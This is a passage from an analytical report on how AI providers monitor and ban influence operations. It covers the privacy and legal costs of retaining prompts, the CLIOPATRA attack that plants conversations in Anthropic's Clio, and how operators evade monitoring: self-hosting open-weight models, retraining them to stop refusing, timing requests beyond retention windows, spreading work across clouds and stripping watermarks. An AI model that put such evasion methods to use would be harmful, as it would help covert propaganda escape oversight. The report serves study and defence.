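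A ban can do much more damage, especially to an organisation that depends on the model. If the provider closes an API customer's account, everyone who uses that customer's app may lose the service, including people who had nothing to do with the suspicious requests. An appeal helps only if someone answers it in time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" tell users the reasons for its decision, and it's hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

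Appeals to an outside body could catch mistakes that a company's own reviewers repeat. RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes between social media companies and their users, decided more than 10,000 cases in the year to March 2026. Account suspensions were among the main complaints.

A provider needs the strongest evidence before it accuses someone publicly, because restoring an account doesn't undo the news coverage. Other companies may also act on the indicators that a provider shares, so a person could lose several accounts because of one mistake. In its report, Anthropic named the French agency and the Turkish technology company but identified the Kenyan operator only by a marketing alias.

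Even a correct accusation can harm the reputation of someone who wasn't accused. Anthropic found no evidence that the Kenyan government was involved in the tweets, but a reader could easily conclude that Wandayi had ordered the ones that praised him.

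## What does monitoring cost in privacy?

A provider has to store and compare the writing of many uninvolved people to find the few accounts that belong to an influence operation. OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced this intrusion for some businesses by storing less or by letting the customer hold the records, but both measures make propaganda harder to find. People with ordinary chat accounts get less privacy protection, and OpenAI found most of the operations it has described on such accounts.

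Detection needs several things, each of which affects users differently:

| What detection needs | Why | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts and answers | To reread earlier requests once a later one looks suspicious | The assurance that nobody can steal, leak or subpoena the text |
| Links between accounts | To show that several accounts serve one operator | The ability to keep a job, a political cause and an illness apart |
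| Staff access | To judge what the text is for | Confidentiality from strangers |
| Sharing with companies and authorities | To find the operation elsewhere | Control over who else learns about them and acts on it |

### Why one request at a time isn't enough

A provider has to keep some trace of each request to notice that 29 accounts in Bangladesh were sending the same instruction. It doesn't know in advance which accounts will matter, so it has to keep a trace of everyone's requests.

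The storage period also determines how slowly an operation can run before the provider can no longer see the pattern. With 30 days of records, an investigator can see four or five batches from an operator who sends one a week. If the operator sends one every 45 days, the investigator never sees more than one at a time.

A provider could store less than the full text, such as a hash, which is a short code computed from an instruction. Identical instructions produce identical hashes, so the 29 accounts would still match. But changing a single word produces a different hash, and an investigator who finds a match would have no text to read. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company already keeps hashes like these briefly for a technical feature, even for customers with zero data retention. The document doesn't describe using them to look for misuse.

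Anthropic and OpenAI both now say that they need to look across requests, though their examples are mostly about hacking. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that storing more data would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

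### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

The table below lists the main API terms in late 2026. "Covered Models" are Anthropic's most capable models, currently the Fable and Mythos 5 series. The last column is an inference from the terms.

| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and answers | What the provider would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | OpenAI logs them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | Campaigns with long gaps between requests |
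| OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI doesn't keep them, with a few exceptions | Requests that look suspicious only together |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores them and OpenAI's software analyses them together | Anything that OpenAI's staff would have to read |
| Anthropic, standard | Anthropic deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions | Campaigns with long gaps between requests |
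| Anthropic, zero data retention | Anthropic doesn't keep them unless its systems flag them | Requests that look suspicious only together |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | Anthropic or the cloud company keeps them for at least 30 days | Campaigns with long gaps, or spread over several clouds |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer can store them, and receives the alerts | Operations that the customer runs |

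Anthropic's two descriptions of its standard retention policy are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much of an ordinary API customer's history an investigator can read. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises deletion within 30 days, while the technical documentation says Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default except for Covered Models.

Anthropic may keep flagged text much longer, for up to two years, even under zero data retention, and may keep the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. The same limits apply to flagged consumer chats. A false alarm can therefore reduce an innocent user's privacy even if nobody bans the account. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because these contain so many personal details.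 A mistake like that could now lead Anthropic to keep someone's work history and home address for two years.

The 30-day rule for Covered Models may do little against influence operations for now. In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, it found no influence operators using those models. They used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, for which eligible customers can still get zero data retention. Even the Fable models have a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers' internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

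### What remains under zero data retention

Zero data retention is hard for an unknown operator to get. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and Anthropic arranges it through its sales team. The Bangladeshi operator would probably not have qualified, but a marketing agency or a company that sells a writing app might. OpenAI makes such customers responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules, so it is largely up to the app's owner to find a propagandist among them.

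Some content stays on the provider's servers even under a zero-retention contract. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, keeps data for 29 days. Files that customers upload through either company's file service can stay until someone deletes them, so an operator who stored a doctrine file this way could leave it behind.

OpenAI also treats billing information, usage statistics and other metadata separately from customer content. This metadata includes the schema for structured output, which lists the fields that the customer's program expects in each answer. A field called "fake_reporter_name" would be a useful clue, but fields for a headline and a body reveal very little, and operators can easily choose less revealing names.

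OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for specific models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then keep flagged content and have people read it. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which would give someone running an influence operation time to move elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a few hundred fake comments would count as severe risk activity.

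The newer systems try to let software detect patterns without showing the text to the provider's staff. OpenAI announced one, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the customer can keep the data on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. They could close an account on that basis, but they couldn't search X for tweets that ChatGPT had written, as they did in "Fish Food". A customer who disagrees with a decision can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text, but a propagandist has no reason to do so.

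Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, designed with more than 100 companies, in which alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. But if the customer is an agency like LKM, which ran the fake French newsrooms, the alert would warn the suspect. Anthropic gives hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials as examples of what the software looks for, and doesn't mention propaganda.

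Zero data retention was never available for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. An individual who wants to discuss politics in private therefore has fewer options than a business customer such as a bank.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

Many businesses use Claude through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock and the version Google manages, the cloud company handles the customer's data, and any retained text stays in that company's environment. Anthropic handles the data for Microsoft Foundry and for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate Amazon service.

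Suppose the Bangladeshi operator had divided the 100 runs equally between Anthropic's own API, Foundry, Bedrock and Google, and everyone kept records. Anthropic would have held records of 50 runs, and Amazon and Google 25 each. To see the whole operation, the companies would have had to compare their customers' prompts, which would have created a new privacy problem for the other customers in those records.

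Customers sometimes don't know what data their cloud company keeps. In a Microsoft forum post, *Zero Data Retention on Azure Open AI DataZone LLM Deployments*, Choueiter (2025) wrote that Microsoft had approved a request to turn off logging but hadn't made clear whether the exemption was full or partial. This is only one complaint, but it concerned an organisation that handles personal and medical data.

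A reseller's account mixes many people's requests, so an investigator looking for propaganda there may have to read unrelated users' homework and medical questions first. If the reseller has zero data retention, the provider can't sort past requests by content.

### How private is Clio?

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets researchers study how people use Claude without reading the conversations. Claude summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio discards any group of conversations that is too small or comes from too few accounts. Claude then describes the remaining groups, again leaving out private details, and a further check removes any descriptions that still contain them.

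Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. A model rated how closely each text identified who it was about, and they counted anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation as private. About 10% of the raw conversations contained such information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The rating model was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

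These results are good, but nobody in that test was trying to extract a secret. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack on a local copy of Clio in which researchers planted conversations in its data. They invented 100 medical chats, mixed them with 1,000 real chats from a public dataset, and tried to learn each invented patient's disease, already knowing the patient's age, gender and one symptom.

When Claude models ran the copy, the best attack identified the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details alone. A more cautious version answered for only 17% of patients but was right every time. A Claude model still named the disease in 49% of its first-stage summaries. That is far above Anthropic's 1.5%, at least partly because every chat in the attack was about someone's health.

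The attack became much less effective with more data. Among 100,000 chats, even an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease for only 2% of patients, though the extracted diseases were again all correct. The researchers argue that this is still a serious breach for those patients. They tested the final privacy check separately and found it unreliable.

Before Anthropic published group descriptions from three outside studies in August 2026, it commissioned a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits and could not identify any users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording had survived in the description.

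This doesn't refute *CLIOPATRA*, because the Imperial team worked from finished results and didn't plant anything. Anthropic considers planting impractical, since an outsider wouldn't know when it was collecting data or what question it was asking. *CLIOPATRA* replies that someone involved in a study, or an acquaintance, might know. Anthropic's argument seems reasonable for a stranger but weaker for an insider.

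Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies. That should protect users better, but a minimum of 50, for example, would hide a group made up of the 29 accounts from Bangladesh.

### When investigators return to the accounts

Safety investigations give up much of this protection. In them, Anthropic keeps small groups, traces results to accounts, and skips the final check for private details. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual, but this applies to Anthropic's use of Clio for aggregate research. The two uses aren't completely separate, because when a research study finds rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the grouped results to its safety team.

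An investigator needs the names and the text to ban the right accounts, but will also see whatever else the user wrote. If 10% of conversations contain identifying details, as in Tamkin and colleagues' sample, someone who reads 200 will find such details in about 20. These might be the incriminating parts if the user is a real operator, but an innocent user might have written about a divorce or an illness.

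An operator's account can also contain private information about other people. Anyone who thoroughly investigated the Iranian opposition network, for example, would have had to read some of the material it used to profile people inside Iran, who may never have used Claude.

Under Anthropic's rules for Covered Models, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access. The log should discourage idle browsing. It doesn't notify users when someone has read their conversations, although eligible organisations can get their own access logs.

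### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives political opinions special protection. A company may process data that reveal them only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. A legitimate interest in preventing abuse can justify processing ordinary personal data, but it isn't one of these exceptions. Another exception covers opinions that people have clearly made public themselves, which applies more clearly to a published tweet than to the prompt used to write it. A further exception covers substantial public interest, but only if EU or national law provides a basis for it.

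In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data covers a whole set of data if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate out at collection. A month of chatbot prompts could easily contain one. The invented opinions of fake voters may not deserve this protection, but a provider can't tell them from real ones without processing both. So it is unclear which exception to the ban a provider could use to search Europeans' prompts for propaganda.

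Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. Anthropic checks its published research against draft EU guidelines, under which nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about them, or infer something specific about them. Account linking can't meet this standard, because its purpose is to connect records about the same person.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. California's privacy law treats religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive but doesn't list political opinions, and the First Amendment restrains the government rather than private companies. So American providers are mostly free to read political prompts if their terms allow it.

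American law does more to limit disclosure. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally requires the government to get a warrant to obtain the content of communications from covered services. A service may volunteer content in some situations, such as a life-threatening emergency. It may share account records more freely with other companies than with the government. Congress wrote the Act for email and remote data storage, so it is unclear how far the Act protects conversations with a chatbot.

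Authorities can also order a company to keep data. In the US, the government can require a covered service to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to directly order many online services in another to preserve or hand over evidence. They can do this only in criminal cases, and running an influence operation isn't always a crime. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" after the cases in its September 2026 report, but doesn't specify what it shared in each one.

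A private lawsuit can extend storage too. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case that The New York Times and others had brought against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats users had erased. The obligation to keep new data ended that September. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to keep. A promise to delete text after 30 days is weaker protection than zero retention, since a court can override it.

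### Objections to reading political writing

One civil-liberties objection is that people write less freely when they know a company may be examining their politics. An exile who wants help with a leaflet has more to fear from exposure than a hired propagandist, who can open another account. The size of this chilling effect is hard to measure because people who decide not to write leave no record.

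A second objection is that a tool for finding coordinated propaganda can also find coordinated dissent. Tamkin and colleagues consulted experts on privacy and civil liberties while developing Clio, and one concern that came up was government access to data. Anthropic strictly controls access, limits how long it keeps data, and designed Clio so that analysts can't sort conversations by location. But analysts can sort them by language, and a group of political conversations in Georgian probably comes mostly from Georgians. Access controls also do little to stop a government with a valid court order from obtaining the data.

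Critics can also object to what the monitors look for. For example, most of the election activity that Anthropic removed before the 2024 US vote was ordinary campaigning. A provider has a better reason to inspect someone's political writing if that person is deceiving voters than if they are openly helping a candidate, so the objection is weaker against a search limited to covert operations. However, such a search may still require the provider to read many honest campaigners' prompts.

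Anthropic argues that being open about Clio is better than building it in secret. It says that after hearing from civil society groups, it made changes such as testing Clio in more languages and explaining the privacy protections more clearly. These are improvements, but they don't restrict which political conversations its safety team may examine.

The threat reports publish parts of what users typed in private. They quote operators' internal documents and name some of their online aliases, which helps other companies find the same people and lets outsiders judge the evidence. Some details are harder to justify, such as the tax questions from self-described scammers in OpenAI's "Date Bait" case. The questions are decent evidence of what those users did for a living, but they also show that investigators read what people asked about their taxes.

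## Can operators avoid monitoring by running open-weight models?

Operators can avoid the model provider's monitoring by running open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, and an operator who runs it on private machines sends no requests to OpenAI or Anthropic. CopyCop, a large Russian network of fake news sites, very likely works this way. But operators still have to publish what the model writes, and social media companies and outside researchers can catch them when they do.

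### Who can see the prompts

| Arrangement | Who could read the prompts | Who could cut the operator off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, such as Claude, from its developer | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model from a hosting company | The hosting company, if it keeps records | The hosting company, though others offer the same model |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own machines | Only the operator | Nobody |

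An operator can also rent a bare server and install the model on it. The server's owner then knows who pays the bill but normally doesn't look at what the machine is doing.

A hosting company that runs the model itself could do much of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, such as comparing prompts across accounts, but it has less incentive to. Hosting companies generally forbid deception in their terms of use, but some advertise that they don't store prompts. Among influence cases where the first clue is public, none of those clues came from a company that rents out open-weight models. Such companies may rarely look for influence operations, or they may close accounts without telling anyone.

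The developer of an open-weight model has little control over it after release. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, points out that someone could track or restrict downloads, but nobody can monitor how people use the model afterwards. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

If a report says only that an operator "used DeepSeek", we don't know who could have seen the prompts, because DeepSeek runs its own chatbot and API but also lets people download its models.

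### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described covert campaigns against the Communist Party's critics as "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan one against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the plan had six parts:

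1. Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi.
2. Attack her views on immigration, partly by sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents.
3. Use fake accounts and real internet users to stir up anger about the cost of living.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Direct attention to American tariffs and away from relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

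ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report. The report covered the first five parts, left out Inner Mongolia, and said the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI found that the accounts that posted the hashtag from this report, and the memes that went with it, mostly dated from late October. In November the same memes appeared with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, which suggests the same operators had corrected their Japanese. An X account that attacked Takaichi in November had spent a few days in January insulting the dissident Li Ying and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The ChatGPT user had described attacks on both.

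The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. They listed more than 100 tactics, some of them offline. Operators had reportedly posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and had forged documents from a US county court to try to get a platform to remove content. OpenAI couldn't check most of this. But the user also reported that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, under 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. Someone who only wanted to impress a superior would probably have reported a higher figure.

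The reports said that the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork, mostly with open-weight models on local machines. One said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are Chinese language models, while YOLOv8 recognises objects in images and can't generate text. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had experimented with these models, and experiments alone would not show that they had run a campaign on them.

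ChatGPT's refusal apparently didn't stop the campaign, but we don't know whether the operators used an open-weight model instead. The posts OpenAI found didn't seem to come from its own models. One account on the art site Pixiv had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but nothing indicated which tool had made them. The campaign had 300 operators available, so people may have written much of the text.

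### CopyCop's own servers

The evidence of self-hosting is much better for CopyCop. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the network's websites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from a Moscow research centre and Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The network set up at least 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025. Several facts suggest that Dougan runs the models himself:

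- The Washington Post and the US Treasury reported that the GRU paid for his AI servers.
- A web address linked to him hosted the login page of a chat program that people use with models on their own servers.
- In an interview with French media, he showed a script that calls Ollama, software for running models locally.
- At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, he complained about the bias of Western models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train a model on.

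Together these are convincing, though the version of Llama the network uses is less clear. Recorded Future suggests two popular uncensored versions, partly because an article on a CopyCop site mentioned a "knowledge cutoff" of January 2023, supposedly when the model's training data ended. The firm gives Llama's own cutoff as March 2023 and acknowledges that models can get this date wrong.

The date was public because someone had published the model's reply along with the news. The reply included a note that the user seemed to want an article rewritten and formatted as JSON. A reply on another site contained a complaint that the source text was unclear and a request for more context. Readers could therefore learn part of an instruction that no provider had seen, and it was much like those that LKM, the French agency, sent to Claude. Recorded Future thinks that uncensoring a model can make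 it worse at following instructions. These versions of Llama are also very small by current standards, so size may have been the bigger problem, and a larger model might not make such mistakes.

Despite the errors, Recorded Future says that CopyCop's stories routinely reach Category Three or Four on the Breakout Scale and have reached Five, which is higher than most of the operations that used ChatGPT. The stories that spread usually involve faked videos, invented whistleblowers and friendly influencers, while the AI-written articles mostly make the websites look like real newspapers. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted any mention on social media, and a weak model is good enough to write the filler on the other 29.

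### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of a state research institute in 2010. Its plans became public through a leak that two Vanderbilt University researchers discovered. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* made the material available to other researchers. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) says the 399 pages describe a system for watching Taiwanese politicians, following public opinion during elections and running influence campaigns. Defense One (2025) reports that the company spreads its material through a system called "GoPro" and that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

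In principle, GoLaxy could do without Western providers more easily than Dougan could. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says that GoLaxy's public AI platform works with DeepSeek-R1 and the supercomputers of Sugon, a Chinese company that has also invested in GoLaxy. But GoPro might use a different model or different hardware. The documents are also better evidence of what GoLaxy planned and sold than of what it achieved. Firstpost reports that the company had collected data on American lawmakers, but that nobody had yet observed a direct campaign in the United States.

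GoLaxy has many competitors. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese industry of for-profit firms that do censorship, surveillance and propaganda work for the state. The team behind Data Center Bandwagon used ChatGPT and probably worked for such a firm.

### Agents on Chinese models

In September 2026 The New York Times described campaigns in which AI agents did nearly all the work, opening fake accounts, filling them with posts and coordinating the messages. The article, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), says groups in Iran, China and Israel built hundreds of agents on downloadable Chinese models, in most cases after turning off the safeguards. Anonymous American officials said the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing, and they traced two others to Israeli companies.

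The Iranian accounts posed as residents of big American cities, tagged journalists and politicians in comments, and had nearly 80,000 followers. They seem to be the network that Meta disclosed in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). According to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers. If they are the same network, the campaign was fairly small on Meta's platforms, however many agents were behind it.

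The most detailed case is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders came from the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* quotes its co-founder, Maor Sellek, as saying that this was defensive research on how people could misuse DeepSeek. His statement is at least good evidence that the company used DeepSeek, since he had no obvious reason to invent that detail. For the Iranian and Chinese campaigns, readers have only the officials' statements.

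Sellek also said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents weren't very successful at getting attention. So people apparently bought the accounts and handed them to the agents. Even if the purpose was research, the people who read the comments didn't know they were taking part in an experiment.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Micah Musser, then a researcher at Georgetown University, estimated in 2023 how much a provider's monitoring could cost an operator. His model compares three ways of producing short social media posts. If a team writes n usable posts, the average cost of each is:

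- By hand: w / L
- With a monitored model: (w / αL + C + λP) / p₁
- With an open-weight model: (w / αL + C) / p₂ + F / n

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts someone can write in an hour. With a model, people only check drafts, which they do α times as fast as writing. C is the computing cost of each draft. p₁ is the share of the monitored model's drafts that are good enough to use, and p₂ is the same share for the open-weight model. λ is the chance that a draft leads to detection, P is the cost of resuming work afterwards, and F is the cost of setting up the open-weight model.

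| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, w | $1.41–9.53 an hour | Job adverts and reporting on Russian troll farms |
| Posts per hour, L | 5–25 | The same |
| Speed-up, α | 2–10 times | Studies of programmers with AI assistants |
| Computing, C | $0.0006–0.024 per draft | Prices in 2023 |
| Cost of a detection, P | Half an hour to two hours of wages | Musser's guess |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, a post written by hand cost $0.44, and a model saved money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three quarters were usable, an operator who needed 10 million posts would save about $3 million.

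Monitoring can eliminate that saving if the only alternative is writing by hand. In the same example, a detection rate of about 4% per draft would be enough to make the operator stop using the model. An open-weight alternative limits the cost that monitoring can add, because the operator won't spend more on evading detection than the monitored model's better performance is worth. If the open-weight model performs 90% as well as the monitored one, perfect monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

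The paper also gives a much higher figure, $740,000, for an even smaller gap, where 75% of the monitored model's drafts are usable and 70% of the other model's are. The two estimates are inconsistent. Putting the average values into the paper's formula gives about $96,000, so the lower estimate is probably closer to what the formula implies.

A monitored service is cheaper for small campaigns because it avoids the setup costs of an open-weight model. Musser assumed that $600 of extra training would make an open-weight model as good as a monitored one, and that the monitored one had a detection rate of 0.1%. Under these assumptions, the open-weight model became cheaper above roughly 130,000 posts, with a plausible range of 38,000 to 420,000. Training a better model from scratch for $4.6 million paid off only above 410 million posts.

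The weakest assumption is that detection leads only to a ban and an hour or two of lost work. A threat report can also expose the client and every account the investigators have found, so an operator who fears exposure has more reason to leave a monitored service than the model implies. The assumption may be about right for an operator who doesn't care about publicity.

### The same calculation with cheap tokens

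Lower AI prices make little difference to the result. In 2023 GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens, or $0.0024 for a 40-token post. Prices now vary by model and host, but the table assumes an open-weight price of $1 per million tokens, or $0.00004 per post. It applies this price to both models in the example, with 75% and 70% usable drafts, again for 10 million posts and with no setup cost.

| | 2023 assumptions | $1 per million tokens | $1 per million, people check 1 draft in 20 |
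|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a draft | $0.101 | $0.089 | $0.0045 |
| Most that monitoring can add to the total | $96,000 | $84,000 | $4,300 |
| Detection rate at which the operator switches | 1 in 950 drafts | 1 in 1,080 | 1 in 21,000 |

Computing already cost much less than paying people to check the drafts, so even free tokens would hardly change the middle column. Reducing the checking has a much larger effect. Once few people are involved, a better model saves very little labour, so the operator has little financial reason to accept even occasional bans.

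The last column assumes that software can filter out the bad drafts. If it can't, the operator publishes them, as CopyCop did. The column also leaves out the cost of accounts, which Musser says may exceed the cost of writing. IntelEye lost nine out of ten of the accounts it bought, and no language model, open or closed, would have prevented that.

### Why do operators still use ChatGPT and Claude?

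The Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were still using ChatGPT, although most large operations would have left monitored services by now if money were the only consideration. OpenAI called it "ironic" that Chinese operators had used American AI to attack American AI, and said it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice".

Quality is a poor explanation for why operators use closed models to write short comments. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and they are better than the 2023 GPT-4, which Musser assumed in one example would always produce a usable post. The gap may matter more for long articles that have to satisfy an editor, as in Bogus Bylines, or for complicated software like the Malaysian platform.

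Language doesn't explain much either. CopyCop publishes in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, apparently with a small version of Llama, although no one seems to have checked how good the Swahili is. The leading Chinese models write fluent English. An operator in China might still trust an American model more to write like an American mother or clerk, whether or not it is better at this.

Convenience is a stronger reason. ChatGPT needs no server, accepts uploaded documents, and generates images. The Data Center Bandwagon team used it to add text to stock images and to remove hyperlinks from lists, and installing a model would be a lot of work for such small tasks. But DeepSeek's own chatbot is available in China without a VPN, so convenience can't fully explain why operators there went to the trouble of reaching ChatGPT. Chinese services also censor political topics, which may hinder even an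 operator who wants to attack a dissident.

Operators who wanted to use AI agents used to have a stronger reason to stay with closed models. The 2026 campaigns suggest that open-weight models can now run fake accounts, though not very well; *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* calls the campaigns crude. Closed models probably keep more of an advantage in long programming jobs, but an operator could build the software with a closed model and run the accounts with an open-weight one.

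Habit probably matters a lot. The user behind the Takaichi plan described colleagues who had local models, but still took the reports to ChatGPT. Musser recalls that analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes in the 2010s, and that AI-generated images became common in propaganda only after the tools became easy to use. He adds that a government department whose importance depends on its number of staff may not want to save labour.

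These explanations all rely on operators who kept using monitored services. Providers can't count those who left or never came, so the steady supply of ChatGPT cases doesn't show what share of all operations use these services. Refusals may push some operators to unmonitored models, but the user in the Takaichi case kept telling ChatGPT about the campaign after the refusal.

### Catching an operation without its prompts

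Social media companies can judge accounts by how they behave, without knowing which model wrote the posts. The ChatGPT user estimated that within the first few days, platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts that attacked Takaichi. In the Tech and Tariffs case, X had apparently suspended a group of related fake accounts independently of OpenAI's investigation. These examples suggest platforms can act quickly, but operators can replace accounts, and nobody knows how many accounts the platforms missed.

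Agents could make this harder. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, says they can "blend in and look more like a human user". An agent can vary its wording and reply to what a stranger said, so platforms will have to rely more on devices, network connections and how accounts were acquired.

Researchers can trace a network through its websites without access to any company's records. Recorded Future traced CopyCop through domains registered in batches, shared servers and at least 43 throwaway email addresses. A server that very likely hosted the 35 American sites also hosted part of "Truefact", an invented fact-checking organisation that published in several languages. An operator who generates every article on a private machine can still expose the network by hosting its sites on the same server.

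The same approach can work on social media. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* found links between accounts that promoted the chipmaker Nvidia and an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Such investigations take time and usually start after the material is public, while a provider can sometimes see the plan before the first post.

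Companies that host open-weight models could do some of the missing monitoring of operators who rent from them. For example, they could search prompts for the domains and account names that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, if they keep the prompts long enough.

Provenance marks are less promising for text. A typical watermark secretly divides the possible words into two halves, differently at each point in the text, and nudges the model towards one half. A detector with access to these divisions then counts the favoured words. An ordinary 40-word post would contain about 20 of them by chance. A detector that flagged any post with more than 30 would still wrongly flag about 340 in every million ordinary posts, and a stricter limit would miss more watermarked posts. Longer articles are much easier to test.

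The bigger problem is that someone who runs the model can also remove the watermark. Musser described the watermarks of 2023 as "shallow" for this reason, and hoped that researchers could build watermarks into a model deeply enough to survive further training. Even a permanent watermark would only show which model wrote the text, and honest people use the same models.

The operators' intentions are hardest to recover without a provider's records. X can see that a group of accounts attacked Takaichi on the same day, and a researcher can find the server behind a fake newspaper, but neither can see the operators' plan or what they report to their boss. When operators run their own models, outsiders have learned these things mainly by luck, as when GoLaxy's documents leaked and when Dougan showed his script to a television crew.

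## Do account bans stop influence operations?

No published case shows that a ban by OpenAI or Anthropic ended an influence operation for good. One Russian operation came back within months, and others had websites, staff or a radio station that a ban left untouched. A ban may still delay operators or make their work more expensive, and telling others about it lets them act too. Each of these effects needs different evidence:

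| Effect | What would show it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the operation | The same operators and clients stay inactive on every platform for years | None |
| Delaying it | A gap in its output soon after the ban | "Stop News" websites that seemed inactive from December 2024 |
| Raising its cost | Less or worse material from the same staff | Fewer AI-generated images from Stop News |
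| Exposing it | Others act on what the provider tells them | Anthropic's ban of the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI |

Ending an operation requires stopping the client as well as the contractor, because a client who loses one firm can hire another. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that investigates disinformation, says generative AI has made such services cheap enough for "a lot more firms" to offer.

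### Did the bans come before the audience?

All nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report had already reached the public in some form. For example, fake accounts on X were praising the Kenyan energy minister, and videos matching the Bangladeshi operator's output had appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic nonetheless says that seeing operators plan and write often lets it disrupt an operation "before it gets off the ground".

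The report's surveillance section describes the closest thing to a ban before launch. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor. The user had also invented more than 255 social media accounts, but Anthropic saw no sign that anyone had used them. Anthropic thought they were fake accounts intended for later use, though it also describes the names as part of a "synthetic training corpus", so they may only have been test data.

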